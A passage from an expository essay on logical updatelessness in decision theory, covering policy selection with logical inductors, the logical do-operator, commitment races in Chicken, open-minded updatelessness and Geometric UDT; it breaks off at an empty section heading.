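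Suppose the agent can run the inductor until day n. It chooses its policy on day f(n), where f is a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as log n. With logarithms in base 2, an agent that runs its inductor until day 1,048,576 chooses its policy on day 20. Writing m for f(n), the rule is

best_n = the p in Π_n with the highest E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

A(n) = best_n(P_n).

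Here Π_n is a list of candidate programs, E_m is the expected value according to the prices on day m, and U(x) is the agent's utility in decision problem x. The chosen program takes P_n, the prices on day n, as input, and A(n) is the resulting action. The agent occasionally explores by picking a program from the list at random.

The rule refers to problem x because the number n may be so large that nobody has yet traded a sentence containing it. The early market therefore estimates how well a program does in x while knowing only that the policy for x is chosen on day m. The program can look at the real n later. The list of programs also has to grow slowly. If many new candidates arrive at once, the market probably overrates the one with the highest estimate. With slow growth, a trader can identify the top candidates and bet against them until the estimates are right.

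Exploring among policies gives the agent better information than exploring among actions. A predictor that can run the inductor past day f(n) can foresee which policy the agent will pick, even when the agent picks at random. The agent therefore sees how others respond to a policy they expected. The candidate for the security guard's job could not learn this from an occasional unforeseen theft.

### What policy selection gets right

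The agent solves the 5-and-10 problem because exploring corrects any false belief about taking the $10.

The agent pays in the logical mugging if the market on day f(n) can't yet compute the digit. That market gives odd and even roughly equal odds, so paying looks like the best policy, and the later self carries it out despite knowing the digit. If the market can already compute the digit by day f(n), the agent refuses. A slower-growing f would make the agent pay on easier digits too, but it would then choose its policies using worse beliefs and take longer to reach sensible ones. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because anyone who wants to pay on easy digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

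In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs its inductor until day g(n), which is before day n but well after day f(n). The agent can therefore compute the forecast, but only after choosing a policy that the predictor can foresee. When the agent chooses, it doesn't yet know the forecast, which still looks as if it depends on the policy, so it chooses to one-box. If the predictor fills box B whenever it considers one-boxing at least 95% likely, the agent can do slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time, using randomness that the predictor can't foresee. It then earns an average of almost $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predicted probability of one-boxing, the best policy is to one-box every time.

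Demski also considers the termite letter, a case in which an EDT agent pays. Decision theorists call this XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" in logic, because the letter arrives if either the house has termites or its owner will pay, but not both. He models this by having the predictor run a copy of the agent that has received the letter, whether or not the predictor then sends one. The early market's probability of termites is the same under either policy. If 1% of houses have termites, an owner who pays receives a letter 99% of the time and loses an average of $990, while an owner who refuses loses nothing to the letter. An agent using policy selection therefore refuses, even though it evaluates policies by conditioning on them, as EDT does with acts.

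The method can fail if the agent has the crucial fact from the start. Demski imagines somebody who builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. The agent should plant the flowers, and policy selection gives this result if the agent chooses its policy before it can work out that it exists. But if its starting information includes axioms about itself or data from its senses, it may already know when it chooses that its creator has run it, and see no reason to plant anything.

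For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski offers only a plausible outcome, in which each agent cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other to. This isn't an equilibrium, since each agent could gain by cooperating a little less.

### Where policy selection fails

According to Demski, policy selection doesn't solve *Troll Bridge*. In his version for this agent, crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and crossing while exploring is worth 0 because the troll blows up the bridge. The argument by Löb's theorem still works, because once the early market has processed a proof that crossing yields 0, the agent crosses only when it explores. Making f grow more slowly only postpones the failure, because the early market eventually reaches the proof as long as f keeps growing.

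Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted to cross. Demski replied that the proof would ruin that trader at once if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as it is proved, but that the argument may fail if the inductor only becomes more confident quickly. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) followed up on the exchange and reported that the bridge might be passable after all. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that an agent with a looser connection to logic could escape the proof, but he finds this unprincipled because tightening the connection would improve the agent's beliefs and make its decisions much worse. That seems a fair complaint, since the method's results are supposed to improve with more thinking.

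Stuart Armstrong proposed a more direct approach. The agent looks for muggings at the beginning and immediately decides how to respond to them. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. He also doubts that an agent can sort all information into what it should use and what it should ignore. With policy selection, the agent doesn't have to sort the information, because it chooses a response to the information as a whole.

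Demski still calls the method a dirty trick. It works only if f is set so that the policy is chosen after the market's beliefs have become sensible but before the market learns what the agent should be updateless about, and the method provides no way to determine when that is. He also thinks it only partly achieves reflective consistency. The chosen program might have little reason to replace itself with an equally fast one, since it could look up what the other would do and copy it. But it remains in place even if further thought would have led to a better choice.

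### Early beliefs about later questions

In policy selection, the earlier self gives its advice as a program, which must cover whatever the later self runs into. Alternatively, the later self could ask what its earlier self would have believed about a particular question. The earlier self may never have considered that question, so its beliefs have to work more like an algorithm that can answer questions as they come, rather than just a list.

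*UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* explains why the standard logical inductor can't do this. By any given day, its traders have had time to bet on only a limited number of sentences, but the number of questions about what an action would do in some situation grows exponentially with the length of the situations. The inductor also can't price one sentence in isolation, because traders may base a bet on the price of any other sentence, and the market has to count everything a trader has spent to determine whether the trader has run out of money.

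The proposed repair places the sentences in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with each sentence on the floor that matches its length. A trader on one floor can look only at prices on that floor and below, from the same day or earlier. It decides how much money to spend there, how much to leave for the next day and how much to take upstairs. To price a sentence, the market then has to settle only finitely many floors on finitely many days, each with finitely many sentences.

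In this way, an early stage can assign a probability to any sentence, though this takes some extra calculation whenever the later self asks. Under the proposal, thinking time could be proportional to the question's length, since longer questions take longer to read. The proposal does not yield a working decision theory. Its inventor tried to make the inductor behave well enough for one but got stuck on technical problems.

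### Asking what another strategy would have earned

Half a year before policy selection, Demski had tried to reach updateless behaviour without going back to early beliefs. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) assumes that the 5-and-10 problem has been solved, so the agent has a trusted set of axioms for logical counterfactuals, and whatever they imply about an untaken action is correct. These axioms alone don't make the agent pay in the logical mugging, since a correct counterfactual wouldn't imply that paying changes the digit. Demski therefore has the agent use them to evaluate whole strategies over a sequence of problems.

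Suppose the agent faces problems numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has a finite list of strategies. Before each new problem, it does the following.

1. For each strategy on the list, it asks what its average utility over all the earlier problems would have been if it had always acted as that strategy recommends.
2. It compares the results with the average for the strategy it followed last time.
3. If another strategy's average is higher by more than a fixed margin ε, it switches to that one. Otherwise it stays with its current strategy.

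Suppose the problems are logical muggings that use consecutive digits of pi. Always paying would have averaged about $4,950, while always refusing would have averaged $0. The agent therefore pays, even when it knows the current digit.

Demski proves that the agent's long-run average is at most ε below that of the best strategy on its list. The proof requires that each strategy's average eventually settles and that the effects of any finite number of early mistakes fade. Once the averages have settled, no other strategy can keep overtaking the current one by more than ε, so the agent stops switching. If an early decision has permanent effects, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent will ignore those effects when it makes the decision.

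A more serious weakness is that the answer depends on which sequence the problem belongs to. If the sequence contains only the muggings in which the digit is even, always paying would have lost $100 every time, so the agent refuses, even though the predictor and the digit are the same as before. Demski compares the sequence to UDT's prior, since both determine which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests using the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to, but doesn't expect anyone to find a sequence that suits all problems.

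A reader described the method as adding artificial logical uncertainty. Demski agreed that one could see it that way, but thought it was more like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. His description seems accurate and shows why the sequence matters so much, since the agent knows every digit but acts as if it might be facing any of them.

Demski later preferred policy selection because it doesn't require an arbitrary sequence of this kind to produce updateless behaviour, and doesn't assume that somebody has already found the correct logical counterfactuals. But the agent then has to rely on early beliefs, whereas the averaging method can use the best information available.

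### Forgetting what depends on the choice

A third approach is meant to make the agent forget only the facts that its own choice determines. *Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar, 2026) develops this approach from a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who can predict what she will do offers to take her to town, but only if she will pay once she gets there. In Hebbar's version, the rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and paying costs her 1.

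Once the traveller is in town, paying leaves her with 999 and refusing leaves her with 1,000, so CDT and EDT agents refuse unless they have bound themselves to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. FDT is supposed to recommend paying, because the traveller's decision function also determines whether the driver rescues her. But whether it does depends on how she treats her knowledge that she is already in town.

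The do(…) notation in FDT's formula leaves this open. An intervention on a physical act cuts the links that lead into it. Forgetting the facts downstream of the act first would make no difference, because they are in the future and nobody has observed them yet. But a logical fact can have effects before the agent acts. For example, the rescue is downstream of "my algorithm pays", yet the traveller knows about the rescue before she decides.

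Hebbar calls the corresponding operation on logical facts the logical do-operator. It can be defined in four ways.

| | Keep known downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the choice | option 1: refuses to pay the driver | option 2: pays the driver |
| Leave these links in place | option 3, which is EDT: refuses to pay the driver | option 4: pays the driver |

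Under options 1 and 3, the traveller still takes the rescue for granted, so she compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, and refuses. Under options 2 and 4, she forgets that she is in town and works out again, for each choice, whether she would be. If her algorithm pays, the driver rescues her and she gets 999, but if it doesn't, he leaves her there and she gets 0. She therefore pays, even if she never committed to paying.

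Options 2 and 4 lead to different choices in a logical version of XOR blackmail. Suppose that early in life you prove that exactly one of two things will happen: you will die soon, or you will set fire to $10. Burning the money doesn't affect whether you die soon. Under option 4, burning it is still evidence that you will live, so you burn it. Option 2 removes the links that make it evidence, so you keep the money. Hebbar is unsure which option is better, but expects option 4 to be more favourable to cooperation with distant agents whose decisions are only correlated with one's own.

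He also doubts that the case could arise. In the termite case, the owner learns the "exclusive or" from a letter. Hebbar's agents don't update on observations, because doing so could count the same evidence twice. They would have to derive the "exclusive or" by logic alone, and it is hard to see how they could if burning the money had no logical influence on dying. Someone who accepts that the case could arise also has an updateless reason to refuse to burn the money, because before she found the proof she would have wanted to commit to refusing. But she may not have heard of updatelessness at that point.

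### Why it still refuses to pay for a digit

In the logical mugging, the operator doesn't set aside enough of what the agent knows. The agent's choice determines what the predictor thinks the agent would do, but not the digit. The agent therefore still treats the digit as even and counts paying as a loss of $100, so it refuses under all four options. Hebbar accepts that, to pay, an agent would need a separate form of logical updatelessness based on what it would have committed to earlier.

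The operator does better when the known fact is a forecast. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a forecast that depends on the agent's choice is downstream of it, so the agent forgets the forecast it has computed, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and one-boxes. If the predictor's whole program is "return 2", the forecast isn't downstream, so the agent remembers it and takes both boxes. Weaker predictors require this distinction. But the agent gets the million only if the predictor can foresee its choice, and a predictor that searches for short proofs may be unable to do so when the agent first has to work out a complicated graph.

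### Where could the graph come from?

The agent still needs a way to tell which facts count as downstream. Hebbar proposes inferring this from patterns of probability, much as statisticians infer physical causes. For example, if two coins are tossed separately and a bell rings whenever they match, the coins are independent until one learns whether the bell rang. This pattern suggests that the coins influence the bell and not the reverse. An agent that assigns probabilities to logical facts could look for similar patterns among them.

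However, the patterns disappear once the agent knows the facts. A statement with probability 1 is independent of everything else, so a forecast that the agent has already computed no longer appears to depend on its choice. The agent needs the graph to work out what to forget, but it has to forget something before it can infer the graph. Hebbar recognises that an agent would need some extra way to erase logical arguments or return to an earlier state of belief. The agent could use a logical inductor's earlier prices, but it would then have to choose which stage to return to, the same problem that policy selection faces.

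His other candidate avoids ignorance altogether. In the theory of computation, the information that two strings share is

I(X; Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the string or pair of strings. If producing both together takes less than producing each separately, they have something in common. Similarly, two logical facts could count as dependent if the shortest proof of both is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. Once somebody has proved what a program returns, for instance, it takes little more to prove what an exact copy returns. The agent can make this comparison even if it already knows both facts. Since people and programs often become confident of a mathematical statement without a proof, Hebbar would extend the measure to less rigorous arguments.

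One reader objected that this measure can detect only positive dependence, whereas in ordinary probability one fact can also make another less likely. Another replied that a proof of one statement can never make a second statement harder to prove. That is true, but it means the measure differs from ordinary dependence. The measure is also symmetrical, so the direction of an arrow must be inferred from patterns among several facts, and different graphs can fit the same patterns. Hebbar expects that in a realistic graph with many facts, some further pattern would usually determine the direction.

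For now, he guesses the graph intuitively and revises the guess until it fits the patterns. This is more than FDT had before, because the guess can turn out to be wrong. But he acknowledges that a full formalisation would have to work without it. Another reader objected that he wants a theory to capture the true reasons for a decision, yet compares theories partly by whether their verdicts seem right. The objection has some force here, because intuition helps both to draw the graph and to judge the result.

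### What each approach sets aside

The three approaches give different answers because they set aside different things.

| | Policy selection | Averaging over a sequence | Logical do-operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sets aside | whatever it learns after stage f(n), when it chooses its policy | which problem in the sequence it is facing | known facts downstream of its choice |
| What it needs | a stage with sensible beliefs but no crucial knowledge | a suitable sequence and correct logical counterfactuals | a graph of logical dependence |
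| Does it pay for a digit of pi? | yes, if the digit is still open at stage f(n) | yes, if the sequence has enough odd digits | no |

An agent can use policy selection to set aside a fact if it chooses its policy before learning the fact, and it can use the do-operator if its choice determines the fact. For example, an agent built to plant flowers may know from the start that it exists, so it can't choose a policy before learning this. It can still use the do-operator to set the fact aside, because its existence depends on whether it would plant the flowers. For a distant digit of pi, only policy selection works, because the agent can choose a policy before it knows the digit, but its choice doesn't affect the digit.

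An agent could use both, with the do-operator for predictions and a policy chosen early for digits. This would fit Demski's suspicion that all-upside and mixed-upside cases need separate mechanisms. The agent would still have to choose the policy at a stage when it knows enough to understand the offer but hasn't yet worked out the digit.

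## How much should an agent think before it fixes its policy?

An agent that faces a logical mugging can understand the offer and judge how reliable the predictor is without calculating the digit. When it faces another agent with its own plans, it often can't separate the facts it needs from the facts it may later regret working out, because it has to know how the other agent thinks to choose a good policy. If it fixes its policy too early, it relies on poor beliefs, but if it waits too long, its choice already depends on facts about the other agent, who can exploit this.

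### A game of Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, race towards each other. Each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. A's payoff comes first.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| A dares | 10, 0 | −90, −90 |

Suppose A works out what B will do and then makes the best reply, daring if B swerves and swerving if B dares. If B can foresee this, B dares and gets 10, while A gets nothing. But if A commits to daring before it has worked out anything about B, and B learns of the commitment, B does best to swerve, and A gets the 10. B has the same reason to commit first. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they crash.

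The value of committing early depends on the probability q that A assigns to B committing too. Committing is worth 10(1 − q) − 90q to A. Suppose that waiting leads A to swerve if B has committed, and both to swerve if B hasn't. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − q), so committing is better if q is below 1/19, or about 5%. If A has hardly thought about B, it might put q at 2%, which makes committing worth 8 and waiting 4.9. With more thought, A would notice that B is in the same position and may reason the same way, so q would rise. But A might also find that B has already committed, and would then have to swerve. A therefore has a reason to stop thinking and commit while q is still low. If B does the same, both lose 90.

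This is a commitment race. People had been discussing versions of the problem since 2009, and Kokotajlo (2019) described it in general terms in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are both bullies, who threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, who give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control those who commit later.

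Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. Two agents that never meet can still race to commit if each can work out what the other's program does. Even a rough guess about the other agent's incentives is a crude simulation of that agent, so an agent can fall behind just by thinking about game theory.

Agents can end up in conflict even if they commit only to resisting bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different formulas for fairness. Suppose they must divide 100 acres, A can use all of them, B can use only 50, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each side 50 acres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it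 could use, which is about 67 acres for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 acres in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they are wise enough to see this problem coming. They do better as a group if everyone thinks for longer, but each gains individually by committing sooner. People seldom make threats that would be harmful to carry out, but he doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI could make its threats credible by altering its own code and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is glad that he had no way to bind himself. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

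*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. That left the more modest claim that, if both sides race anyway, the proposal might keep a small overlap in their demands from escalating into disaster.

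### Learning everything and using only some of it

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues that an agent would face the same problem if it learned all the facts first and then decided which to use. Suppose A has learned that B is committed to daring, and asks itself whether to use this fact. If the fact influences its answer, A sees that ignoring it would lead to a crash, so it uses the fact and swerves, as B foresaw. If the fact doesn't influence its answer, A is following a rule it fixed when it knew less, which is being updateless. No general rule can sort the facts safely, because the agent must either look at them to apply the rule or settle the rule without them.

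An agent could avoid this problem if it knew where each fact would be useful. In Soto's example, someone needs a digit of pi only for a television quiz. She could resolve to calculate the digit there, answer the question and then forget the digit, which would leave her free to pay in a mugging. But agents rarely know in advance which situations they will meet or which facts will matter there. Soto and Demski's framework, in which agents learn logical facts from a logical inductor, left open what the agent should update on.

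The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could settle this with an intermediate stage of thought. In Demski's policy selection, the agent chooses its program at an early stage f(n). Ngo suggested first running the inductor only to stage f(f(n)), then using its beliefs at that stage to decide how to use stage f(n). If f is the base-2 logarithm and stage f(n) is day 20, stage f(f(n)) is day 4.

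This would spare the designer some of the choice, but the prices on day 4 are likely to be even worse than those on day 20. Soto's argument applies again, because anything the inductor has worked out by day 4 influences the result. Soto thinks real agents are better described as selecting policies with a small, quick part of themselves that keeps learning. This lets them correct early mistakes, but it means their policies are never completely fixed.

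### Does an updateless agent have to avoid information?

Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness, because an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. It responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning a fact can harm an agent only if it changes the agent's choice in a way the earlier self would have rejected. In Chicken, an updateless agent can watch the other driver dare and still carry out its policy of daring.

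Soto agreed, and said that talk of agents being "scared" to learn was a caricature. An updateless agent may learn anything, but its prior has to determine in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns. Others may exploit the agent if its actions depend on a lot of what it learns, and it may crash if they depend on very little. Different priors settle this differently, so two updateless agents can still choose policies that clash. Yudkowsky's point answers the worry about learning, but the drivers crash because of the beliefs they used to choose their policies. Demski has described two UDT agents in the same room as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

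Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a program improves at the board game Go, it finds it easier to beat a person but not a copy of itself. Coordination may be like playing against a copy, since better reasoners find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. They might still coordinate easily if the gains in cooperation are much larger, but that needs a separate argument.

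Someone in the discussion proposed a way to discourage bullies without always crashing. The agent first offers a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 5 to each driver. If the other driver is committed to daring, the agent dares with a small probability r. Daring then gives the bully 10(1 − r) − 90r, which is less than 5 if r is above 5%. A bully that can foresee this does better by accepting the coin toss.

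The agent risks fairly little by making the threat, since at 5% it loses 4.5 on average against a driver that dares anyway. But Soto replied that the other agent could in turn punish any idea of fairness that differs too much from its own. The proposal works if the other agent responds to incentives and accepts roughly the same idea of fairness, but agents with different priors may differ on these points.

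It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. They win a great deal if their prior is right, but may be ruined if it isn't. Agents that update and yield avoid the crashes, much as gamblers who stake only a limited fraction of their wealth survive longer. But these agents may lose most of what they have to bullies.

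### Revising the prior without updating on evidence

An agent that commits early may also choose a policy that doesn't account for possibilities it hasn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) distinguishes learning that a possibility is true from becoming aware that it exists. A closed-minded agent ignores new possibilities and keeps its original policy. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with had it been aware of them, then follows the best policy under that prior, as far as its earlier actions still allow. It doesn't revise the prior in response to ordinary evidence. It may also revise the prior when it discovers better principles for setting priors, but the paper leaves the details for later.

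Their example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before choosing her own. A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and makes the best reply to it, while a "crazy" one always dares. Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy is p, and the payoffs are those in the table above.

If Alice's policy is always to dare, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 10, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −90. Her expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, where p is the probability that the predictor is crazy. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, a normal predictor dares, and she gets 0 against either kind. Daring is therefore the better policy if p is below 10%.

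Now suppose that crazy predictors haven't occurred to Alice. She plans to dare, expecting the predictor to swerve, but it dares, and only then does she realise that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and loses 90. Suppose instead that she is open-minded and decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 20%. Under that prior, daring had an expected value of −10, so she swerves.

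She has not updated on the predictor's move. If she had settled on 5% instead of 20%, daring would have been worth 5, and she would still have dared. She would have crashed even though she could tell from the predictor's move that it was crazy, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved. An open-minded agent can therefore still do itself great harm for the sake of a situation it knows it isn't in.

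Open-mindedness also lets the normal predictor exploit Alice. If it foresees that she will settle on 20%, it can dare just to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets nothing, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 10 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version of the agent, which keeps its old policy if revising it would let others exploit it. At 20%, this Alice dares and can expect −10. They show that no version can always avoid exploitation and also always follow the best policy by the revised prior, and they prefer to follow the best policy. This seems reasonable, because an agent that ignores a serious danger to avoid being tricked makes itself worse off by its own estimate.

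Alice's choice depends on whether p is above 10%, but the theory doesn't determine p. One popular rule for new possibilities is to keep the probabilities of the old hypotheses in the same ratio. If Alice considered one hypothesis twice as likely as another, she should still do so after adding a third. But this rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the third, and critics point out that becoming aware of a possibility can also be evidence about the old hypotheses.

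Macé and colleagues also leave open how to set a prior over logical facts, what logical counterfactuals mean, and whether to update on logical evidence. They rely on a distinction between discovering that something is possible and learning that it is true, which is harder to draw for facts learned by computation. Suppose Alice studies the predictor's program and finds that it returns "dare" whatever she does. If she had never thought of such programs, she learns both that they are possible and that this is one of them. Under open-minded updatelessness, she should revise her prior to include such programs but not update on the fact that this is one. But she learned both from a single calculation, so she must choose the new prior already knowing what the predictor's program does.

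Soto thinks that open-mindedness leaves the trade-off in place and only helps to find partial commitments that look safe. One defender answered that if an agent has specific reasons to expect harm from staying open-minded, the theory itself can recommend stopping, and that otherwise the agent has no good reason to stop. But Macé and colleagues recognise that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, and therefore a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent that noticed this would have a reason to become closed-minded before its opponent did, which would restart the race to commit first.

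### Priors that give weight to nonsense

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* reaches a similar position by starting from the problem of learning. An agent needs a broad prior to discover what kind of world it lives in, but a UDT agent never stops giving the absurd worlds in that prior their full weight.

His example is Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward any agent whose policy everywhere else is to act on updated beliefs. Suppose the prior gives equal odds to Earth and Lizard World, and paying in counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing, a UDT agent on Earth refuses, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth and there are no lizards.

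Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have if it had updated only on what it learned up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps advancing. The agent is always updateless about recent facts but eventually updates on each of them. It can keep paying in a series of muggings that each use a new coin, but it eventually stops paying a predictor that keeps coming back about the same coin. Demski doesn't insist on this rule but uses it to show that UDT can fail to learn, even though solving a decision problem assumes that the agent has already learned which problem it faces.

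Ordinary Bayesian agents can also have absurd priors, such as a belief that a god will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski answers that an updating agent can lower the probability of such beliefs as evidence arrives, whereas a UDT agent always weighs Lizard World by its prior probability. Another objection is that worlds that punish a policy might cancel out worlds that reward it. Demski admits he overstated the danger, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel.

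Demski also defends his view against the charge that it merely makes agents inconsistent. Suppose people build an AI to use the human prior, but can't tell which of two candidates that is. They would want the AI to find out rather than stay updateless between the two. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still learning which prior we should endorse. This is a good argument for updating on something, but it doesn't show where to stop. In the discussion, he responded to the objection that agents can't in general distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones, since someone could punish an agent for revising its prior just as for any other update. He was willing to assume this problem away in the theory, provided that agents still behaved fairly sensibly where the assumption failed.

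Demski and colleagues sketched results on when UDT agents would keep their own way of deciding, but these results depend on assumptions. One critic noted that a programmer's choices in building an AI today may correlate mainly with other people's choices, while the AI's own decision a thousand years later may correlate mainly with those of other superintelligences. If so, the programmer and the AI could rate the same action differently even with the same prior.

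### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also suggests treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. In his example, a predictor returns five times because of the same coin flip, asking for $100 each time. The agent starts with $500, and each payment would have earned it $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes of the coin flip, rather than its expected wealth.

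| Payments | Wealth if the coin favoured the agent | Wealth if it didn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, which fits the feeling that one should pay, but not forever. But the calculation assumes that both sides end up with nothing if they can't agree. If the losing side could keep its $500, it would have no reason to pay even once.

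*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops the idea with a puzzle about an AI that doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives the two hypotheses equal odds and can find out which is true within three seconds of starting. Filling a universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If only the actual universe matters, the best policy is to find out which they value and fill the universe with that, which is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. UDT chooses this policy, so here it learns in the ordinary way.

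But suppose each hypothesis also assigns full value to what the AI would have made in the other universe. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours.

| Policy | Value if puppies are right | Value if rainbows are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| find out and make the right thing | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows whatever the evidence shows. If people value puppies, this is a disaster that the AI could have avoided in three seconds. Giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero would remove the problem, but Demski thinks human values may be nosy.

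Geometric UDT begins with a fallback policy π₀, which is what an agent that updates would do. It then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback,

Π_i [V_i(π) − V_i(π₀)],

where V_i(π) is the value of the policy if hypothesis i is true. The agent considers only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback. This restriction is necessary because, as a commenter noted, two losses multiplied together would look like a gain.

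In the nosy case, the fallback is to find out what people value, which is worth 90 if puppies are right and 100 if rainbows are. No other policy scores higher on one hypothesis without scoring lower on the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback. The agent departs from the fallback when another policy scores higher on both. If Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers were two hypotheses about what a single agent values, and each counted output in the other's universe, the agent would make the swap, because it would yield 10^20 of what each hypothesis values instead of 10^10.

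The resulting policy still maximises expected utility under some prior, but not necessarily the agent's own. In the puppy case, the fallback is optimal if the probability of puppies is 10/19, or about 53%, because the two hypotheses then count equally (90 × 10/19 = 100 × 9/19). Demski calls this the fair prior and the agent's actual beliefs the honest prior.

One critic saw no reason to depart from the honest prior, arguing that if both universes count equally under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which one the AI is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that people who are unsure of their true values want the AI to serve those values, and that Geometric UDT is better by that standard. It is better than an updating agent, since no hypothesis can do worse than the fallback, but it isn't always better than UDT. If the rainbow hypothesis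 is right, always making rainbows is worth 200, and Geometric UDT gets only 100. Its advantage over UDT is that it avoids getting nothing if the puppy hypothesis is right.

The method also has trouble when one hypothesis assigns exactly the negative of another's utilities. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product is always zero. Even if some policy would score higher than the fallback under every other hypothesis, the agent has no reason to prefer it. With a very broad prior, every hypothesis may have such an opposite. Demski suggests requiring agreement only within a coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the right values, but has not worked this out.

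Geometric UDT also doesn't pay in a single logical mugging if the two hypotheses are that the digit is odd and that it is even, and each is scored only on the outcome in its own case. Paying would leave the "even" hypothesis $100 below the fallback with no gain in return. The agent could agree to pay if a second predictor offered the opposite deal, so that each hypothesis stood to lose $100 and gain $10,000. The agent must still choose a stage of its thinking from which to take the hypotheses, because once it has calculated the digit, only one hypothesis is left and there can be no bargain.

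## Why not simply update on every fact one computes?

An agent that updated on everything it computed would never have to choose an earlier stage of its thinking to return to. It could still be updateless about its observations, using its latest calculations to work out what each policy leads to under a prior over the ways the world might be. A reader of Soto's work on logical updatelessness proposed this division between observations and computations.

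### What the middle position keeps and gives up

Under this proposal, the agent never has to keep an early mathematical belief after a later proof contradicts it. If it has misjudged a policy's consequences, it can find the mistake by calculating further. The proposal also keeps much of UDT's appeal, because in many of the standard cases the problematic fact is one the agent observes rather than computes.

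| Problem | How the agent learns the fact | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | sees the million | takes only box B |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | sees that she is in town | pays the driver |
| Counterfactual mugging | hears that the coin landed tails | pays $100 |
| Logical mugging | calculates the digit | refuses to pay |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | runs the predictor's program | takes both boxes |

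In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent can't compute the forecast, so it one-boxes. The proposal gives up only the gains in the last two rows. The reader doubted that logical muggings would be common, and suggested that an agent expecting one could commit itself beforehand, for instance by building another agent to face the predictor. Soto replied that the agent would have to do this before it had thought much, so it might make a bad commitment. The reader found that risk acceptable.

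An agent does seem to lose little by updating on digits of pi. Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to dismiss, because there the agent misses out on $999,000 without any gamble, and bargaining can have the same structure.

The middle position discourages clear thinking only in rare cases, but the reader's further claim that it never does so is slightly too strong. Suppose an agent expects a logical mugging and doesn't yet know the digit. It can expect $4,950 if it stays ignorant and pays, and nothing if it calculates the digit and refuses. It would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid the calculation, provided the predictor knew about this.

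### Is a calculation different from an observation?

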